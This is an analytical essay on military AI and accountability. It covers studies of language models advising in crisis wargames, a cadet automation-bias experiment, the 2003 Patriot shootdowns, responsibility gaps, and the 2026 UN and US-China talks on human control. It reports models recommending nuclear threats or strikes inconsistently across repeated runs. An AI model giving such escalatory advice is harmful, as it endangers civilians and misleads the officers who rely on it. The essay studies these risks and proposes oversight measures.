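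The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and neither in others. An officer who consulted it once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

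More alarming wording had a smaller and less consistent effect. Warning that the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike together raised the share of nuclear threats and attacks by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT and GLM, with no clear effect on the other five models. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

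Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared the models with people, so their figures can't show whether a human leader would have been calmer. Max Lamparth and colleagues included national-security experts in an earlier game about a US-China crisis, and Payne notes that the models in that game were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models may be more or less restrained, but the tests give a good reason not to trust a single score. Before using a model in a crisis, a military would need to test it with its own instructions, data and deadlines.

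### How cadets used a machine's advice

In practice, a person will usually read the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it. The best direct test of how future officers handle such advice comes from the United States Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets, tested in May 2025, with members of the public who did the same task in 2022.

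The original public sample had 9,000 adults from nine countries, including people in Chinese and Russian cities. To match the cadets, Kahn and colleagues used only the 702 people who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants saw pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice pictures, they judged ten more, some partly hidden, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then gave an answer, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

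To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues counted how often people switched to a wrong answer because the AI recommended it. They used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer themselves. Cadets made such a switch in 3.9 per cent of these rounds with AI advice, and members of the public in 9.0 per cent. These figures include rounds in which the AI's advice was correct and could not mislead anyone. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for a cadet and 18 per cent for a member of the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

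Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right. Kahn and colleagues give the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as an example. By their account, the cruiser's Aegis system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The Forge essay instead blamed Aegis. In the experiment, cadets and the public showed nearly equal rates of aversion, at 44.4 and 45.1 per cent.

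Those two figures are probably far too high. The cadets had AI advice in 516 easier rounds, and it was correct in about half of them, or roughly 258. The study counts 229 of these as aversion because the cadet did not change the original answer. But cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice pictures correctly, so in most of the 258 rounds they had presumably already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The measure seems to count agreement with the AI as rejection of it, so it can't show whether the cadets' training left their aversion unchanged.

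The result on automation bias doesn't have this problem, because anyone who switched to a wrong answer must have started with the right one. But the experiment tested only one kind of automation bias. People can also miss something because the machine gives no warning. The investigators of the Minab strike described this second kind in staff who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

### What training appeared to change

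Cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The public changed its answers about equally often in both cases. Neither group distinguished clearly between AI and human advice.

Kahn and colleagues interpret this as cadets adjusting their trust to the evidence. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but the "tested" adviser in this experiment was right no more often than the other, because the researchers had made its accuracy random. The same habit could lead officers to trust a poorly tested system if their army told them it was ready.

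The study can't show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets knew more about AI than the public sample and included more men (72 per cent, compared with 43 per cent). The public sample came from several countries, and the cadets took part three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. West Point also selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences, but only an experiment that randomly assigned cadets to the training could isolate its effect.

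Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study of the full public sample suggests that knowledge of AI matters, but not linearly. It found a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. A short introductory course might therefore make officers trust software too much. Better software could have the same effect, because an officer who has seen 200 correct recommendations has little reason to check the next one carefully. Other research has found that people make more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

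### What the experiments imply about different militaries

Very little of this evidence compares states directly. Lin-Greenberg's teams played the role of American planners, and the officers he surveyed were American. He recommends repeating the games with players from other countries. Russia's response to Turkey suggests that greater restraint after the loss of a drone isn't only American, but one pair of incidents can't show how strong that restraint is in Russia or China. Kahn and colleagues' public sample included young people from China and Russia, but the comparison with West Point combined all nine countries. The sample also included civilians, who may differ from officers in the same country.

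The language models gave different advice to different states. On average, Jensen and colleagues' models recommended nuclear threats or attacks in 31 per cent of crisis answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this variation may be sensible, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and several answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. In an earlier benchmark by Jensen's group, which Elbaum and Panter describe, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The two tests used different models and measures, so neither is a reliable guide to how governments behave.

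A model's country of origin was also a poor guide to how cautious its advice would be. GLM and DeepSeek, which recommended nuclear threats and attacks most often, are Chinese, but so is ERNIE, which recommended them least often. Because the models differed, a military's choice of model could affect the advice it gets.

The West Point experiment suggests that U.S. officers with some training can resist bad advice when the task is simple and they can check the answer themselves. It doesn't show that they could do so when they are tired and have a hundred recommendations to review. It shows even less about Chinese officers whose superiors can see when they overrule the software, because no one in the experiment risked a career by disagreeing with it.

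A better comparison would give officers from several militaries the same recommendations and randomly assign each officer either ten seconds or ten minutes to decide on each one. Some would also have to justify every rejection to a superior. Differences between the groups could then show how much officers' decisions to accept or reject recommendations depend on time and career pressure, and how much on national training.

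Even that would measure only part of the risk a military accepts. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, errors will follow even if no individual officer is biased. They interpret Israel's use of Lavender this way. They think early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, better training for the officers would have changed little unless commanders had also required more confidence.

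## Whether speed is bought with accountability

If commanders decide how much checking is enough, they should also answer for the mistakes that get through. Critics of fast targeting argue that making more decisions an hour leaves less time to review each one, so reviewers catch fewer errors, and that no one can answer for a decision that wasn't examined.

### Ten reviewers and a faster machine

Suppose, for illustration, that ten officers check a targeting program's recommendations, 5 per cent of which are wrong. The officers catch 80 per cent of the errors when they have six minutes for each recommendation, but only 30 per cent when they have 36 seconds.

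| | Slower pace | Faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations an hour | 100 | 1,000 |
| Review time for each | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Wrong recommendations an hour | 5 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 4 | 15 |
| Errors missed | 1 | 35 |

The program produces ten times as many recommendations, but the officers miss 35 times as many errors. If they had still caught 80 per cent of the errors, they would have missed ten an hour, so the shorter review accounts for the other 25. Assuming the officers never reject a correct recommendation, the share of approved targets that are wrong rises from about 1 per cent to 3.6 per cent.

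A staff of 100 officers would again have six minutes for each recommendation, but they would still miss ten errors an hour because they would have so many more recommendations to check. Better software could help more than extra officers. If only one recommendation in 700 were wrong, the original ten officers would miss about one error an hour even at the faster pace. Much of the disagreement over speed is about whether software can become that reliable in war, and whether a military would find out before depending on it.

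The fall from 80 to 30 per cent is an assumption, and the real drop would depend on the task. West Point cadets rarely followed wrong advice about simple pictures of aircraft, even with ten seconds or less. But an officer who reportedly had about 20 seconds for a name on Lavender's list could not have read the intelligence behind it.

Short reviews damage accountability most by making it harder for officers to explain their decisions. A computer record can still show which officer approved a strike, but after a 36-second review, that officer may only be able to say that the software recommended the target and nothing looked wrong. Punishing the officer for that seems unfair if superiors set the pace.

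The last step in the critics' argument is the most doubtful, because it holds only if someone has to examine each strike. A commander could instead examine the rules under which a machine fires and answer for those rules.

### How Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft

The Patriot air-defence system is a test case for the argument. American Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and investigators in two countries examined the causes.

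The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, mostly for the US Army, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for fighting a nuclear attack at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the army first fielded the Patriot in the 1980s, crews had instructions not to use automatic mode. After crews used that mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the army came to rely on it, and also reduced the training and experience of its crews. Hawley described the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper.

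Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's radar screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It seemed to be coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

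The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, lists many things that had gone wrong. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew saw little of what else was in the air. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world rather than just those Iraq might have, and a Tornado coming in to land fitted it. The army had also trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If the battery's crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

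On 2 April another Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Accounts of this case conflict. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) gives Central Command's version, in which two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch.

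Hawley writes that nobody meant to fire at that moment. After the Tornado incident, commanders had put their launchers on standby so they could take a second look before any shot. When a false missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to radar interference, the officer in charge told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no real target at the false track, and the missile homed in on the F/A-18.

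The difference matters for accountability because in Central Command's version, people chose to fire at something they had misidentified, while in Hawley's, the officer had either forgotten or never known what the machine would do with an order.

A panel of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriots' operation had been "largely automatic". That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The two shootdowns can look rare, at about one for every 20,000 friendly flights, or alarmingly common, since Hawley counts them as two of only 11 engagements.

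The Patriot cases only partly support the critics' argument. The number of decisions did not overwhelm the crews. In 2004 the general in charge of the army's air-defence centre described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The crews had little time when it mattered, but their training also discouraged them from using that time to doubt the machine. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if the rules require human control.

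### Who answered for the Patriot errors

Central Command's investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement.

In the F/A-18 case, an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order about the launchers, because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the army taught them. Central Command apparently rejected the recommendation. Its spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young operators responsible.

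The institutions changed more than the punishments suggest. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The Army added further checks on decisions to fire and began teaching crews to question the system's output. British commanders wanted a check of each aircraft's identification signal after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. Hawley was only partly reassured, and wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script.

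The inquiries explained the errors well and produced some real reforms, but nobody was punished. Investigators are known to have recommended punishment for only one person, an officer on duty that night. Not punishing the crews may have been right. But the British inquiry also blamed the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the training, which other people had approved, and none of the published findings names those people. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents involving software, argues that choices by senior procurement officials and defence contractors were central to the Patriot errors.

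Public accounts of more recent mistakes are often vaguer. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* quotes the Navy's assurance that "appropriate accountability actions have been taken". Outsiders can't judge from that phrase whether the right person was held accountable, or for what.

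### What the law can and cannot assign

International law can hold a state responsible without finding any soldier guilty. If its armed forces carry out an unlawful attack, the state must stop the violation and make reparation, which can include paying compensation. It can't avoid this by blaming its software. But an honest and reasonable mistake about a target may not break the law of war. In that case the state may owe nothing, though it can still choose to pay. Even when a state owes compensation, the victims often have no court that can make it pay.

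Criminal law requires individual guilt. A person who deliberately attacks civilians commits a war crime, but an officer who approves a strike on the wrong building after a careless half-minute review usually does not.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, includes a rule of command responsibility. Military commanders can be guilty of crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The rule is hard to apply to autonomous weapons, because it depends on a subordinate's crime and a drone can't commit one. The United States, China, Russia and Israel have not joined the court, although it can sometimes try their citizens for crimes committed on members' territory. Ukraine, Britain, Germany and France have joined.

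In their own discipline, armed forces also apply a much broader idea of command responsibility, one that doesn't require a crime. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep when her ship negligently collides with another. The Navy can still remove her from command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. An army could treat the commander of an autonomous weapon the same way.

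### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some critics think autonomous weapons can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, which they call a responsibility gap. For example, a drone that learned to recognise military lorries from thousands of pictures might attack an ambulance. Its programmers never wrote a rule that would make it do so, and its commander sent it to look for lorries after tests in which it left ambulances alone. Punishing the drone would be pointless, and everyone involved could say, with some justice, that they neither chose the target nor expected the attack.

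Filler replies that any such gap comes from a deliberate or negligent choice by an institution. Weapons have never had intentions, and the law has always held the people who use them responsible. A commander who authorises a drone to attack certain targets within certain limits delegates the attack but remains responsible for it. If nobody can predict how the drone will behave in a particular place, the commander should not use it there. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, published a similar reply, arguing that the commander is always accountable for decisions to kill.

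This view also changes what human control means. In May 2026 Vice President JD Vance told Air Force cadets that humans must make life-and-death decisions. According to an essay in Small Wars Journal (2026), humans must indeed remain responsible, but the question is where and when they must exercise judgement for it to be meaningful. Filler, like Directive 3000.09, allows much of that judgement to come before launch.

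The disagreement is largely about what a commander could have foreseen. The Patriot errors support Filler, because there were close calls in 1991 and Hawley wrote his warning a year later. The military could have held people accountable for ignoring these, but chose not to. The ambulance is a harder case if the tests were honest and thorough. A military could still decide in advance that the commander will answer for whatever the drone does, as a captain does for a ship. Commanders would then have a strong reason to demand better tests. But some would refuse to use weapons that might have saved lives, and others would take the blame for faults that only an engineer could have found.

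Filler's focus on commanders also leaves out others who share responsibility. A battery commander in Kuwait could not rewrite the Patriot's software or lengthen the army's training courses. Filler warns that senior leaders can plead ignorance while people lower down take the blame. To close this accountability gap, a military would have to name as responsible both the officer who uses the weapon and the officials who approve its software, testing and staffing.

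### The strongest case for speed

People can also die because a defence is too slow. In 2003, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles hurt anyone in the coalition. A single hit on a crowded camp could have killed many more people than the three airmen who died in the two shootdowns. Even Hawley accepts that a large missile attack would overwhelm people who tried to control each shot.

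People also make mistakes without automation. In March 2026 a Kuwaiti fighter mistakenly shot down three American F-15s, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*. All the crews survived. Soldiers can also be tired, frightened or vengeful. In a series on AI and national security, Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras of the Army War College consider whether an AI instructed to minimise human risk might make more compassionate decisions than a leader who only takes its advice.

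If machines did kill fewer people by mistake, it would be hard to justify keeping them out of the decision, since most families would presumably care more about a relative surviving than about an officer being able to explain the mistake. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, calls it ethically problematic to reject autonomous weapons even if they would cause fewer civilian casualties and less unnecessary suffering among soldiers. Filler agrees that a commander who chooses a slower and less accurate human process just to feel morally safe is accepting avoidable deaths.

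An American officer's account shows the value and limits of human judgement. In 2009 Ray Ramos led a platoon of Army Rangers through a long battle in the mountains of Afghanistan. His snipers and machine-gunners reported enemy movement, radio intercepts seemed to confirm it, and he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) thinks AI that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat, where a child by the road may be playing or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

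Ramos could immediately answer for his actions, but this did not protect the two men he had endangered. His case is good evidence that people take responsibility, but it is no evidence that they make fewer mistakes than a machine would.

The case for speed depends on comparing the errors of people and machines in the same conditions, and militaries rarely publish that comparison. Average error rates are also not enough, because the possible damage from a faulty weapon depends on how long it can keep acting before a person corrects it, as Scharre (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. A gun that attacks a wrong target every ten seconds will make 12 wrong attacks if its supervisor needs two minutes to understand what is happening and stop it. A gun that waits for approval each time may make only one. Every copy of the software may also have the same fault, while tired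 soldiers tend to make different mistakes at different times.

Accountability is partly about punishment, but investigating errors is also how an army learns whether its machines are as accurate as it claims.

Several improvements would have made the Patriot safer in 2003 without slowing it down. Narrower criteria for classifying a target as an Iraqi missile, working identification equipment and the missing codes might each have saved the Tornado. The Defense Science Board also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. The board said the main identification system had already performed poorly in many exercises, and it could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

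### Procedures that try to keep both

Limits set in advance can work at any speed, because the commander has time to think when setting them. In the example above, a rule requiring new authorisation after two shots would have stopped the faulty gun ten attacks earlier, but it would also leave a base undefended against the third real missile. The Patriot's classification criteria were limits of this kind, and they were too loose. Limits also go out of date. Refugees may enter an area an hour after a commander confirms it is empty, and headquarters can't warn a drone that has lost its radio link.

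A minimum review time is easier to write into law but weaker in practice. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and urgent defence would be exempt. Five seconds could stop a weapon from firing before anyone has looked at the screen. But ten reviewers taking five seconds per attack could approve 7,200 attacks an hour, about seven times the faster pace in the first example. The Patriot crew had a minute and still shot down the Tornado. A minimum this short could also make a hurried approval look like a proper review. ARI also proposed that suppliers document their software's known failures before they win a contract, which would give reviewers something to check against.

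Default refusal means that a weapon does nothing unless someone permits it. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli argues that if an autonomous system finishes an action before its supervisor can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority. He would put the permission check outside the AI, preferably in separate hardware, so that an enemy can't get past the check by deceiving the AI. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a fixed time and abort if no permission came.

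The Patriot units tried a crude version of this when they put their launchers on standby. If Hawley's account is right, it failed because the order to get ready also released the missiles. Permission to prepare and permission to fire need to be separate commands that a frightened person can't confuse.

Even a well-designed default of refusing to fire without permission fails when not firing is the deadlier mistake. Hawley writes that after the Air Force took control of every Patriot shot, the units were in effect out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them. An enemy could also exploit this default by jamming the link that carries the permission.

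Logging takes almost no time, and logs can help even when nobody could have intervened. The British board used the Tornado's data recorder to reconstruct what had happened, while the Defense Science Board complained that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes. But Filler warns against confusing a record with accountability, because someone still has to read the record and a person has to answer for what happened. At the faster pace in the first example, the officers would approve more than 23,000 targets a day. Three other officers, each working an eight-hour shift, could recheck a random 240 of these for six minutes apiece. Eight or nine of the 240 would be wrong, and the officers would catch around seven. They could not undo the strikes, but their commander would know within a day that the error rate was too high, and could no longer claim not to know. This would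 work only if the log recorded what each reviewer saw and how long they looked, and if someone outside the unit chose the sample.

Reviewers use their limited attention better when they give more of it to actions that could widen a war. Oktenli wants the amount of human approval to depend on what a system is about to affect, so that a drone may move a camera by itself but needs a person's permission to strike near protected civilian sites. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* proposes compulsory review at points where a conflict might escalate, deliberate delays for the riskiest decisions, and independent teams to challenge the software's recommendations. If ten of the 1,000 recommendations an hour needed extra review, two of the ten reviewers could spend 12 minutes on each. The other eight would have 29 seconds for each ordinary recommendation instead of 36.

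That trade-off would be worthwhile in most wars, provided the right ten reach the two careful reviewers. At 1,000 an hour, software would have to do the sorting. It might easily pick out a foreign warship or a nuclear site, but it could miss a series of small steps that each look harmless, a problem Oktenli also raises. The software would also rely on the same records as everything else, so an outdated entry like the one for the school in Minab could still get through.

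## Agreements on human control and on warning the other side

A military can adopt procedures like these by itself, but they govern only its own machines. Limiting a rival's machines requires an agreement, which governments sought in 2026. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons argued over autonomous weapons in Geneva, and the United States and China discussed AI directly.

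### What the September text contains

The convention's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair summarised the report the following week, according to a United Nations transcript. The report contains the working definition of an autonomous weapon, confirms that the law of war applies to these weapons, and requires control and human judgment so that their use complies with the law. It also lists measures to reduce risk and covers responsibility and accountability. France's delegate described a two-part approach that prohibits some weapons and regulates others.

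The report offers "elements" that a future agreement might include, and it is not binding. According to the United Nations transcript of the final day, Türkiye said that even the paragraphs with the word "must" only restate duties a state already has. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly". On that reading, a commander who chose the search area and the type of target an hour before launch could still be in control of the attack.

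The text deals with unlawful attacks much more than with escalation. Suppose a war has stayed within one strait, and an autonomous boat sinks an enemy destroyer in another ocean. The destroyer is a lawful target, so the attack could comply with the law of war and still widen the conflict.

### What the United States and Russia reportedly removed

The draft had been stronger until the last day or two. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised version dated 3 September, one day before the group adopted the report. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a Washington Post account based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to the Post, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked outside observers to leave. The two delegations each had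 about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had.

The two governments reportedly deleted from the report a requirement that a person review any target identified by AI before an attack. Read literally, this clause would have ruled out a drone that searches an area and chooses a tank to attack, which American policy allows after senior review. It might also have ruled out a gun that fires by itself at incoming drones. That is a plausible reason for Washington to oppose the clause, though neither government has explained the deletion. The clause would not have applied to target lists like those in Gaza and Iran, because the report covers only autonomous weapons.

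The two delegations also removed the requirement that these weapons operate predictably and reliably. According to a UN transcript, the chair had widened the clause on predictability earlier in the talks to cover a weapon's effects as well as its operation. Strictly applied, the wider clause could have limited escalation, because militaries can't test their swarms against a rival's, and a state would therefore have had to keep its swarms away from the rival's. A looser interpretation would have required only good results on a test range.

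Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) also blames the two countries for weakening the text, and reports that the final version no longer refers to the design and development of weapons. IANS adds that explainability and traceability were also removed from it. Traceability, which lets investigators reconstruct why a weapon attacked, would have helped a government show that an attack was a malfunction.

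Diplomats' statements support much of this account. Brazil said in open session that every earlier version of the text had included reliability, predictability and traceability. Austria complained of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. Neither named the countries responsible. The claim about human review of targets has less support because it depends on the Post's reporting. Panama did, however, regret the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice.

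Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a clause allowing only a human to change a weapon's targets and mission parameters. France later listed limits on such changes among the elements missing from the report.

### Each government's reasons

The United States argues that the law of war already requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive harm, whatever weapon they use. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that Washington wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, and that a senior diplomat thought its position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States formally asked at least six countries to support its position. The following week, the American delegate said the group had run out of time on some issues, such as when a state must review a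 modified weapon again. Lack of time could explain why the report doesn't settle those issues, but it is a poor explanation for deleting requirements that had been in the drafts for years.

Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. India and Türkiye also preferred guidelines, according to Le Poidevin. India's delegate said that countries "inhabit different security realities" and warned against stigmatising new technology.

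China was much vaguer. In a short statement, its delegate welcomed the report, supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention, and hoped for a mandate acceptable to everyone. He did not say whether those rules should be binding or defend the deleted clauses, even though China's military newspaper has insisted for years that a human commander must decide. Because the convention works by consensus, Beijing could support further rules in general while Washington and Moscow objected.

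Singapore made the best case for waiting. It called a binding treaty the gold standard, but said a premature one would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons stayed out. Supporters of a treaty could reply that those states have no reason to join until enough others have agreed on a rule. They could also say that ten years of waiting for those states produced a text, which the same states then weakened in a day.

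### What the November conference decided

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November after overnight talks. Seven countries (Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Ukraine supported a protocol or was at least open to one, and that Russia dragged out the proceedings.

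The conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", the conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

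The mandate goes slightly further than another round of discussion, because the group now has to produce an instrument. But no state has accepted a new limit, and any state can block the result in 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement that kept a binding treaty possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that the month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations.

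These positions are a poor guide to how much risk each military accepts. Ukraine has reportedly tested drones that choose their own targets, yet it did not oppose a treaty. It may expect any treaty to exempt the weapons it needs, or it may value the support of the countries that want one. The positions show more clearly which governments want to stay free to change their minds. The three named opponents have all relied heavily on software or drones when using force in recent years, and none wants other states to have a say in how it does so.

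### Three statements by Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed most clearly on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, traces the groundwork to unofficial talks between experts that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened since 2019.

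The statement rules out a launch by software alone, which would be the fastest possible response, so leaders keep whatever minutes they have to decide. Agreeing to it required little of either government, because leaders already want to make the launch decision themselves. The statement covers only that decision, so a leader could still start a nuclear war because of a false alarm or summary from software.

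Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). After another summit in September, Washington announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

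In November the two presidents discussed AI again, in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

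Without a text, neither government can hold the other to specific wording, and officers have nothing to turn into orders. Bessent's word "involved" could also cover a five-second approval. On its strongest reading, the statement would rule out weapons that attack without a person's approval, but the Pentagon's own directive permits those. Either the two governments meant something weaker, or the American side described a rule its military does not have.

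### When a phone call is fast enough

The experts from Brookings and Tsinghua want more specific steps. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view of these steps. The proposals include a military hotline, a shared definition of human control, and limits on cyberattacks that use AI.

A hotline is too slow to stop a fight between machines that is over in minutes, which is the danger people most associate with machine speed. Suppose American and Chinese uncrewed boats start shooting at each other at 14:00 and have destroyed one another by 14:05. Officers need until 14:20 to find out what they have lost. The two defence ministries then need another 40 minutes to establish what happened, agree on what to say and reach the right person, so the call takes place at 15:00, 55 minutes after the last shot.

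But if leaders meet at 17:00 to decide whether to retaliate, the call comes two hours before the meeting. The caller can explain that nobody ordered the first shot and that the surviving boats are returning to port, which the other side can confirm by radar. That may be enough to keep leaders from turning a five-minute accident into a deliberate war. A call could also help in slower crises in which machines don't exchange fire, such as the planned boarding of the Chinese ship.

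A faster hotline would help less than it seems, because even if it connected in ten seconds, the caller at 14:01 would not yet know why the boats were firing. The other side also has to answer, and Beijing did not during the balloon incident.

The two governments could affect the five minutes themselves only by agreeing beforehand on what their machines do. They could, for instance, program uncrewed boats to withdraw for half an hour after any unplanned exchange of fire. In the earlier example of automatic replies, this would cut the next reply to zero and give the governments time to use the hotline. But one side might fire first and then claim the protection of the pause. A navy might accept that risk for an uncrewed boat, since it would lose only equipment, but it could hardly order a ship with 300 sailors not to defend itself.

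### A shared definition and limits on cyberattacks

A shared definition of human control takes effect before a crisis, so the speed of machines is not a reason to reject it, but agreeing on one is difficult. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) noted that the experts had not finalised a common glossary after years of talks. It found that the Chinese side had begun to say more concretely what "meaningful human control" requires, while the Americans did not use the term. The Pentagon prefers its own, deliberately vague phrase about human judgment.

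A useful definition of human control would specify how long an officer has to decide, which the phrase "human in the loop" does not. If it also covered what the officer must have seen and how long the approval remains valid, each side could better judge whether an attack by the other was likely to be deliberate, which is probably the definition's main value in a crisis. If China knows that an American boat cannot fire on a crewed ship without approval, it will reasonably assume that an officer ordered such an attack. Requiring approval makes mistaken attacks less common, but it also makes it harder for the United States to convince China that an attack was a mistake.

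Machine speed matters most in cyberattacks, which could finish before anyone has identified the attacker, let alone called the other government. Only a limit set in advance can help, and a limit on targets seems more practical than one on tools. If the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear command networks by any means, an intrusion there would break the rule whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Under a ban only on attacks that use AI, the victim would first have to show that AI was involved, which could be hard because an experienced human hacker may leave much the same traces.

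Even a clear limit on targets could cause trouble, because governments are unlikely to give up spying on networks, and spying on a network can look the same from inside it as preparing to attack it.

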